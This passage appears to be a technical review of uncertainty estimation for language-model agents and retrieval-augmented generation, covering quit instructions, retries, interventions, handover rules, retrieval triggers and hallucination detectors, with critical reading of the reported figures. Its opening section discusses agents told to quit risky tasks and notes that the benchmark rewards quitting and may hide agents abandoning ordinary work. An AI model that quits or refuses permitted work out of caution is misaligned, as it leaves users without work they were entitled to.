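A language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With the stricter instruction, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Merely permitting the agent to quit raised safety by only 0.17. These are some of the results for the stricter instruction:

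| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness understates how much quitting reduces helpfulness, because the average includes models that hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. The gain in safety still outweighs the loss of helpfulness in these scenarios, but GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness score.

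The test also favours quitting. Every scenario contained a risk, and an agent that takes no risky action gets the full safety score of 3, even if it quits every task immediately. The results don't show how often the instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work. In the Bitcoin example, the agent asked the user to confirm the address as it quit, but the run ended there, so the experiment did not measure whether an answer would have let the agent finish. Bonagiri and colleagues also did not compare the instruction with a threshold on entropy or stated confidence.

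### Trying again

Where a failed attempt does no lasting harm, an uncertain agent can start over. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had web research agents state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each final answer. If the confidence was below a threshold, the agent tried again, up to ten times. If no attempt reached the threshold, the system returned the answer with the highest confidence.

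The researchers set the threshold on separate questions, choosing the lowest confidence above which answers were more accurate than average by a chosen percentage. This method only needs confidence scores that rank answers well. DeepSeek-V3.1 was badly overconfident, and only about 53% of its answers with 90% to 94% confidence were right, but its answers with confidence below 70% were almost never right.

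They tested three kinds of retry on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the average number of attempts:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, English | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 33.8 / 1 | 38.0 / 1 | 29.5 / 1 | 51.1 / 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 / 10 | 50.5 / 10 | 36.7 / 10 | 59.9 / 10 |
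| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2 / 10 | 53.3 / 10 | 38.7 / 10 | 59.9 / 10 |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1 / 3.8 | 51.6 / 2.3 | 41.3 / 5.7 | 59.2 / 3.4 |
| Retry with a summary of the last attempt | 48.7 / 3.3 | 49.2 / 2.1 | 40.1 / 5.6 | 53.4 / 3.7 |
| Retry, avoiding earlier answers | 54.5 / 3.9 | 54.0 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.7 | 54.3 / 3.7 |

Retrying from scratch roughly matched or beat the majority vote in every case, using about a quarter to just over half as many attempts. Telling the agent to avoid its earlier answers gave the best accuracy in three columns but lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on the Chinese questions by five points, perhaps because some of the rejected answers were right. A better way to choose among answers could also improve accuracy a lot. For 70.3% of the English questions, at least one of gpt-oss-120b's ten attempts was right.

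Waiting until the end of a run seems to work better than interrupting the agent partway. Li and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide halfway through research tasks. They compared BrowseConf, which restarts runs that end with low confidence, with a method that makes the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence drops below 80%. BrowseConf was more accurate with both models on all three benchmarks, using a similar number of steps. Flagging runs that ended with confidence below 90% caught 76% of failures. Of the flagged runs, 88% had failed, and restarting the other 12% would risk losing a correct answer.

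A full restart also throws away useful work. Li and colleagues describe ParallelMuse, which reuses parts of earlier runs and chooses where to branch based on uncertainty. Neither restarting nor branching suits an agent that has already sent an email or changed a database, unless it can undo the action.

### Predicting failure and preventing it

A score can predict failure accurately and still lead to bad interventions. An interruption may rescue a failing run, but it may also derail one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the change in success rate as

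Δ = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

They trained a small model to predict failure from an agent's steps, with an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The researchers tried each response with and without calibrated predictions. The table shows success rates in per cent without intervention and with the best of the four versions:

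| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

Intervening helped only on ALFWorld, the simulated household, where agents nearly always failed anyway. The failure predictor was trained on the other two benchmarks but not on ALFWorld, so better prediction doesn't explain the difference. On HotpotQA, nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. After an interruption, agents often dropped a correct answer and began needless searches.

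This kind of intervention would have limited value even if failures could be predicted perfectly. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would raise success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would raise it by 7 to 11 points.

The recommended pilot runs about 50 tasks with and without the intervention. For Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, the pilot gave a failure rate of 89%, a rescue rate of 12% and a spoiling rate of 56%. At those rescue and spoiling rates, intervening raises the success rate if more than 82% of tasks would otherwise fail, so the pilot correctly predicted a gain. However, the failure rate was only 7 percentage points above that threshold, and the spoiling rate was estimated from the roughly one task in ten that succeeded without the intervention.

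A developer can't get these rates from ordinary logs. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that saved runs are enough to compare rules for accepting or escalating a finished result, but that intervening during a run changes what happens next. Zhang, Wan and colleagues measured that effect in *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) by replaying agents to the same point in a task and trying each option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting.

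In their live test, success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0. A handover to the expert subtracts 0.05, and each step carries a small penalty. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of failing at two different points. Ignoring the step penalty, continuing has an expected score of −0.6 at both. If the expert would succeed 90% of the time from the first point, handing over there has an expected score of 0.75. If the expert would succeed only 10% of the time from the second, handing over scores −0.85 on average, so the agent should quit. The failure score is the same at both points, so the agent can't use it alone to choose between handing over and quitting.

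Such cases were common on ALFWorld. At points where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because the order of the scores stayed the same. Training the same kind of predictor on how well a handover turned out, instead of on whether the agent failed, reduced the average shortfall relative to the best option from 0.51 to 0.09.

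That comparison used an ideal expert. The live test had 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked:

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Act on predicted value of each option | 35% | 45% |

The better rule scored only 0.03 more per task than quitting every task at the outset, since a failure subtracts as much as a success adds. The offline gains were also much smaller on other benchmarks. They were 0.03 on GSM8K and 0.02 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA gain could be due to chance. On both, the only help available was for the same model to check its own answer.

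Trying the alternatives roughly doubled the resources needed to collect training data, although in one test a quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the benefit. The method also needs an environment that the developer can return to an earlier state, so it would need a simulation for tasks such as sending real payments.

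## Deciding when to retrieve and whether to trust the result

A model that lacks a fact can sometimes look it up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Many RAG systems search for every question, which takes time and can make answers worse if the passages are off topic. Adaptive retrieval searches only when the model seems to need help:

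1. The model drafts an answer, or just its first few tokens, without documents.
2. The system scores how uncertain the draft is.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the system searches and adds the best passages to the prompt.
4. The model answers again with the passages. If the score is below the threshold, it answers without them.

For this to work, uncertainty has to mean that the model lacks knowledge, and the documents have to contain what it lacks.

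### Searching while the model writes

FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, works one sentence at a time. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the model drafts its next sentence, and the system searches for documents if any token in the draft has a probability below a threshold. The model then rewrites the sentence using the retrieved passages. One version makes the query by deleting the low-probability tokens from the draft, so that a guessed name or date doesn't lead the search to the wrong documents.

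DRAGIN, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2024, decides when to retrieve by combining the model's uncertainty about each token with attention. An uncertain token counts for more if the model attends to it strongly when writing later tokens. DRAGIN also uses attention to choose the words of the search query.

FLARE searches whenever even one token in a sentence falls below a probability threshold, so it can search very often. If 3% of tokens fall below the threshold, a 20-token sentence has a 46% chance of triggering a search. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) found in *Retrieval as a Decision* that, with a threshold of 0.5, FLARE ran a search on at least 98% of the questions they took from Natural Questions.

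Dhole (2025), in *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?*, kept FLARE's sentence-by-sentence approach but triggered a search when several sampled responses disagreed. The model also wrote its own search queries. For example, when asked which of two film directors died first, it might give one date of death and then need to search for the other. The test used 75 questions that each required two facts, and each method was run three times. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

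| Rule | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always search | 0.581 | 4.6 |
| Eccentricity | 0.561 | 2.2 |
| Deg, based on shared words | 0.524 | 1.9 |

Eccentricity maps the sampled responses by similarity and measures how far they lie from the centre. It performed about as well as searching every time, with about half the searches. Dhole concludes that eccentricity had the highest F1, but that was true only in a first trial of about 25 questions. In the larger test it came second by 0.02, a gap that could be chance because its three runs ranged from 0.525 to 0.594.

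The model was davinci-002, an old GPT-3 model far weaker than current models, so the figures may not apply to them. Every check also requires several extra generations. Dhole notes that always searching may be better when the search takes little compute, as keyword search does.

Searching in the middle of an answer also makes the user wait. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the delay for an external source at 100 to 500 milliseconds per search, so ten searches could add up to five seconds. They trained a small network to predict, from the model's hidden states and attention, when token entropy is about to cross a threshold. The signs appear about 8 to 16 tokens before the crossing, so the search can run while the model keeps writing. This cut total response time by up to 43.5% and kept answer quality within 1% of that of systems that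 pause to search.

### Deciding once from a short draft

Wang and colleagues' own method, TARG, makes one decision per question. The model writes 20 tokens without documents, and TARG computes one of three scores:

- Entropy is the average token entropy of the draft.
- Margin is the average of exp(−g/3) over the draft, where g is the gap between the two highest logits at each token.
- Disagreement, which they call variance, uses five drafts sampled at a temperature of 0.7. At each position it takes one minus the share of drafts that have the most common token, and it averages the results.

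With a logit gap of 6, the top token is about 400 times as likely as the next one and adds 0.14 to the margin sum, while with a gap of 1 it is 2.7 times as likely and adds 0.72. The exponential gives close calls more weight, so two tokens with gaps of 0 and 12 have an average score of 0.51, but two tokens with gaps of 6 each average 0.14, even though the average gap is the same.

The logit gap equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities, so a developer can compute it without the raw logits. Measuring disagreement requires only the drafts' text, but it compares them position by position, so "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital" disagree at every word.

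Wang and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with passages from Wikipedia. Each cell shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, the percentage that led to a search, and the seconds added per question. Without searching, Qwen took two to three seconds per question and Llama took about ten.

| Rule | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA |
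|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 60.8 / 0 / 0 | 20.0 / 0 / 0 | 80.8 / 0 / 0 | 35.2 / 0 / 0 |
| Always search | 57.6 / 100 / 3.46 | 14.6 / 100 / 3.83 | 67.6 / 100 / 1.07 | 24.8 / 100 / 1.27 |
| Entropy | 61.8 / 2.8 / 0.88 | 22.4 / 12.4 / 1.76 | 74.4 / 52.4 / 0.50 | 28.8 / 76.0 / 0.97 |
| Margin | 62.2 / 33.8 / 2.17 | 23.0 / 12.4 / 1.76 | 83.8 / 0.1 / 0.02 | 36.6 / 10.8 / 0.42 |
| Disagreement | 61.8 / 0.6 / 0.13 | 22.8 / 18.2 / 1.85 | 83.6 / 0.1 / 0.02 | 36.4 / 8.4 / 0.32 |

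Always searching was the worst rule in all four columns, and margin was the best. Wang and colleagues conclude that margin suits modern instruction-tuned models better than entropy. They argue that these models predict so confidently that their entropies bunch together.

The gains over never searching are less convincing than they look. For Llama on TriviaQA, margin searched for 0.1% of questions, which can change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, yet it beat never searching by 3 points, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. On Qwen, a margin setting that almost never searched scored 61.8% on TriviaQA and 22.6% on PopQA. Searching for 34% of TriviaQA questions and 12% of PopQA questions raised those scores by only 0.4 points each.

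A fair test compares a trigger with searching for the same number of questions picked at random. For Llama on TriviaQA, searching for a random 52.4% of questions would give about 73.9% accuracy. The entropy trigger reached 74.4%, so it picked questions hardly better than chance.

Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. Wang and colleagues chose a margin threshold on Natural Questions and applied it to TriviaQA and PopQA, where accuracy was 5 to 15 points lower than with a threshold chosen for the new dataset. In all four tests, the trigger then did worse than never searching. The prompt matters too. On Natural Questions, asking Llama to think step by step raised the share of questions that triggered a search from 45% to 76% at the same threshold, and accuracy fell from 51.6% to 42.2%.

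With one threshold on Qwen, repeating the check as the answer grew raised the search rate from 6% to 88% and the time per question from 4 to 21 seconds, while accuracy stayed at about 39%.

### Deciding from a full answer

*Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short answer before the system decides whether to search. The uncertainty score is the answer's average negative log-probability per token, and the thresholds are very strict. With a threshold of 0.001, the system searches unless the geometric mean of the token probabilities is at least 0.999. Raising the threshold to 0.01 lowers that cut-off to 0.990.

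When it does search, the method (DTR for short) searches twice, once with the question and once with a passage that the model writes to answer it. It then keeps the documents that are close to both. The table shows average accuracy on five question sets for two sizes of Qwen2.5, with the percentage of questions that led to a search:

| Rule | 7B accuracy | 7B searches | 72B accuracy | 72B searches |
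|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 22.8 | 0 | 31.9 | 0 |
| Always search, ordinary method | 35.8 | 100 | 38.8 | 100 |
| Ask the 7B model if it needs documents | 22.9 | 0.1 | 31.9 | 0.1 |
| DTR, threshold 0.001 | 37.9 | 92.4 | 40.3 | 83.5 |
| DTR, threshold 0.01 | 37.8 | 83.9 | 40.3 | 70.5 |
| DTR without the trigger | 37.8 | 100 | 39.8 | 100 |

Asking the 7B model whether it needed documents was useless for deciding when to retrieve. It answered yes for one question in a thousand, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong without documents. Token probabilities were a much better guide to when retrieval was needed.

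Removing the trigger hardly changes the 7B model's accuracy, so most of DTR's gain for that model comes from its search method. The trigger matters more for the 72B model, which has more built-in knowledge. On TriviaQA, the 72B model scored 62.5% without documents and 64.6% when it always used DTR's search. With the trigger at 0.01, it used the search on only 54% of the questions and scored 67.2%.

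Chen and colleagues give no timings. Their method generates a draft answer for every question and an extra passage for most of them, so it may well be slower than searching once for every question.

### Where the trigger fails

Always searching lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.8% to 57.6% in Wang and colleagues' tests but raised it from 43.2% to 56.3% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different prompts, document collections and search systems, and the gap between their scores without searching suggests that they also marked answers differently.

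Chen and colleagues give a condition for when a search is worthwhile:

P_ret × P_gen > P_param

P_ret is the chance that the search finds the right passage, P_gen is the chance that the model then answers correctly, and P_param is the chance that it answers correctly from memory. If the search succeeds 62% of the time and the model uses the passage correctly 80% of the time, P_ret × P_gen is about 50%. Searching then improves accuracy only on questions where P_param is below 50%. This calculation counts every failed search as a wrong answer, so it slightly understates the value of searching.

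An uncertainty score estimates only P_param. It doesn't measure whether the collection contains the answer, so a model that lacks information about a private company will trigger a search of Wikipedia that finds nothing useful. Uncertainty also triggers wasted searches when many different answers are acceptable. For example, a request to name a grey cat produces an uncertain draft that no document would improve. Conversely, a confident error prevents a search that could have corrected it.

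Wang and colleagues counted how often the margin trigger made such mistakes. They compared each model's answers with and without documents, and split the questions by whether the margin score was above the threshold. The figures are percentages of all questions:

| Model and dataset | Confident and wrong, search would fix it | Uncertain and wrong, search fixes it | Uncertain but right, search spoils it |
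|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 1.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 1.4 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.6 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.4 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

A search would have corrected 7.4% of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA, but the trigger missed almost three quarters of those because the model was confident. On Llama, the trigger missed few but caused far more harm. In five of the six rows, all except Qwen on Natural Questions, searching spoiled more uncertain answers than it fixed. Wang and colleagues read these figures as support for their assumption that searching helps, on average, when the score is above the threshold, but those five rows contradict it.

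Better documents would change this balance, and a trigger could also take their quality into account. Lin and colleagues describe a system by Jia and colleagues that answers directly if the model's estimated risk of error without documents is low. Otherwise it searches, then gives the new answer if the estimated risk with documents is low enough and declines to answer if it isn't. The developer has to set the two thresholds together because only the hardest questions reach the search stage.

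### Why uncertainty falls when documents are added

After a search, the system needs a new estimate of whether the answer is right. The usual uncertainty scores are unreliable here because adding documents lowers them even when the documents don't help.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured how retrieved documents affect uncertainty scores for Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B. On PopQA, Llama's average Deg score, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, was 0.52 without documents, 0.32 with an irrelevant document and 0.05 with a relevant one. Mistral's score fell from 0.48 without documents to 0.05 with an irrelevant document, almost as low as with a relevant one (0.03).

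Some of this fall may reflect refusals instead of false confidence. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the documents. When the passages were irrelevant, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, and identical refusals give a disagreement score of zero. Soudani and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation. When an irrelevant document left Llama's answer unchanged, the Deg score rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.31, so the overall fall must come from questions where the answer changed.

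Soudani and colleagues also set out how a good score should respond to documents. It should fall if they support the answer, rise if they contradict it, and stay about the same if they are irrelevant and the answer doesn't change. To test this, they grouped questions by whether Llama's answer was right before and after a search. The Deg scores are for PopQA:

| Answer before → after the search | What the score should do | Deg before → after |
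|---|---|---|
| Right → same answer | Fall | 0.230 → 0.043 |
| Wrong → right | Fall | 0.588 → 0.035 |
| Wrong → same answer | Rise | 0.228 → 0.073 |
| Right → wrong | Rise | 0.320 → 0.115 |

The score fell in every group. The test is somewhat harsh on the third group because it counts every repeated wrong answer as contradicted by the documents. If the search found nothing relevant, there was no reason for the score to rise.

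The scores also kept some of their value for ranking after the search. Wrong answers still had higher average scores than right ones, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 on PopQA and 0.73 on TriviaQA. But any threshold chosen from scores computed without documents would be far too lenient once documents were added. For example, a cut-off of 0.2 is below all four averages before the search and above all four afterwards.

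To improve the scores, Soudani and colleagues multiply each one by 1.2 − α, where

α = 0.05 × (agreement with the old answer) + 0.05 × (support for the old answer) + 0.90 × (support for the new answer)

Each bracket runs from 0 to 1. The support scores come from MiniCheck, a separate model that checks claims against a text. The uncertainty is multiplied by 0.2 if all three brackets are 1, and by 1.2 if all are 0. This adjustment raised the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.72 on PopQA and 0.80 on TriviaQA. Almost all the weight is on whether the documents support the new answer, so the improvement comes mainly from adding a fact-check. The method also assumes that the documents are true.

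When retrieved passages are misleading, the model can become confidently wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used only questions that the models could answer correctly without retrieval. Misleading passages overrode this knowledge and raised the models' confidence.

Good documents can make confidence much more accurate. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated when given one helpful passage among nine unhelpful ones. With only unhelpful passages, accuracy fell but confidence became more spread out, a better response than Soudani and colleagues found in the older models they tested. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of confidence to 48.7% of scientific claims from memory and 89.3%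 with web search.

### Scoring the passages instead of the answer

Since the quality of the documents matters so much, a system can score them directly. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular language model. They built it as follows:

1. Find five passages for each training question.
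2. Have the language model answer the question with each passage on its own.
3. Give each passage a utility of (a + e) / 2, where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e measures how well the passage supports the answer.
4. Train the small model to predict from the question and passage alone which passages have higher utility and whether the answer will be right.

In use, the language model gets all five passages, and the confidence score is the highest predicted utility among them, so one passage with high predicted utility is enough for high confidence. Because the score depends only on the question and the passages, a system can compute it before the language model writes anything.

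The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers, with Gemma2-9B first and Llama-3.1-8B second. The last column includes questions about things that don't exist.

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | Non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
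| P(True) | 0.73 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| Passage utility | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.82 |

On ordinary questions, passage utility was usually the best score or close to it, and it needed no sampled answers. The version of P(True) in this test used ten samples and a prompt with 20 worked examples. Passage utility had its clearest advantage on questions about things that don't exist, where the models tended to make up a confident answer and then rate it as true. Passage utility is computed without the answer, so that confidence can't inflate it.

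Gemma2-2B reached 68% accuracy when it refused the most uncertain fifth of questions, compared with 65% for the 27-billion-parameter version when it answered every question. The larger model reached 74% with the same refusal rule.

The comparison favours passage utility in one respect. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each language model and task, using answers that another model had marked right or wrong, while perplexity and semantic entropy need no labels. When the ranking part of the training used only the support score e, without these labels, the average AUROC for Gemma2-9B on development data fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Taking the highest utility may also fail on questions that need facts from two passages, since each passage can look useless alone.

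Other methods filter the passages or adjust the confidence. Lin and colleagues describe CONFLARE, which uses conformal prediction to set a similarity cut-off that, with a chosen probability, keeps passages containing the answer. That guarantee doesn't cover questions whose answer isn't in the collection. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) also selects passages by conformal prediction, then uses the model's attention to check whether the answer is consistent with them. *NOVA* (2026) trains a model to account for irrelevant and contradictory passages when it states its confidence.

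### Comparing reliance on documents with reliance on memory

A model may ignore a good passage in its prompt and answer from memory. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) explains and extends ReDeEP, a detector that checks for this inside the model. ReDeEP calculates two scores for each token of the answer.

The external context score measures how much the model uses the documents. For a given attention head, ReDeEP averages the hidden states of the document tokens that get the most attention. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the hidden state of the new token.

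The parametric knowledge score measures how much a model uses knowledge it learned in training. Researchers think the feed-forward block in each layer stores much of this knowledge. ReDeEP applies the logit lens before and after this block and measures how much the two next-token distributions differ. A large difference suggests that stored knowledge changed the prediction.

The hallucination score for a token is then

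R = Σ α × (memory score) − Σ β × (document score)

where the sums run over selected layers and attention heads, and a regression sets the weights α and β. The score for the whole answer is the average over its tokens, so an answer that draws heavily on memory and little on the documents gets a high score.

Wang argues that these scores can differ widely between two answers that mean the same thing. SEReDeEP therefore replaces both with measurements from semantic entropy probes. For memory, it measures how much the probe's output changes across the feed-forward block. For documents, it compares the probe's output at the new token with its outputs at the document tokens that get the most attention. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than ReDeEP's. However, Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict the entropy of a whole answer, so it is unclear what the output means for a single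 token in a document.

Both detectors need access to the model's internals and measure whether an answer relies on the documents, not whether it is true. If a document gives the wrong date, the answer gets a high hallucination score when the model correctly ignores that date and a low score when the model copies it. Lin and colleagues recommend treating such conflicts differently from missing knowledge. A model that lacks a fact needs more documents, but when the sources disagree, the system should compare them or pass the question to a person.
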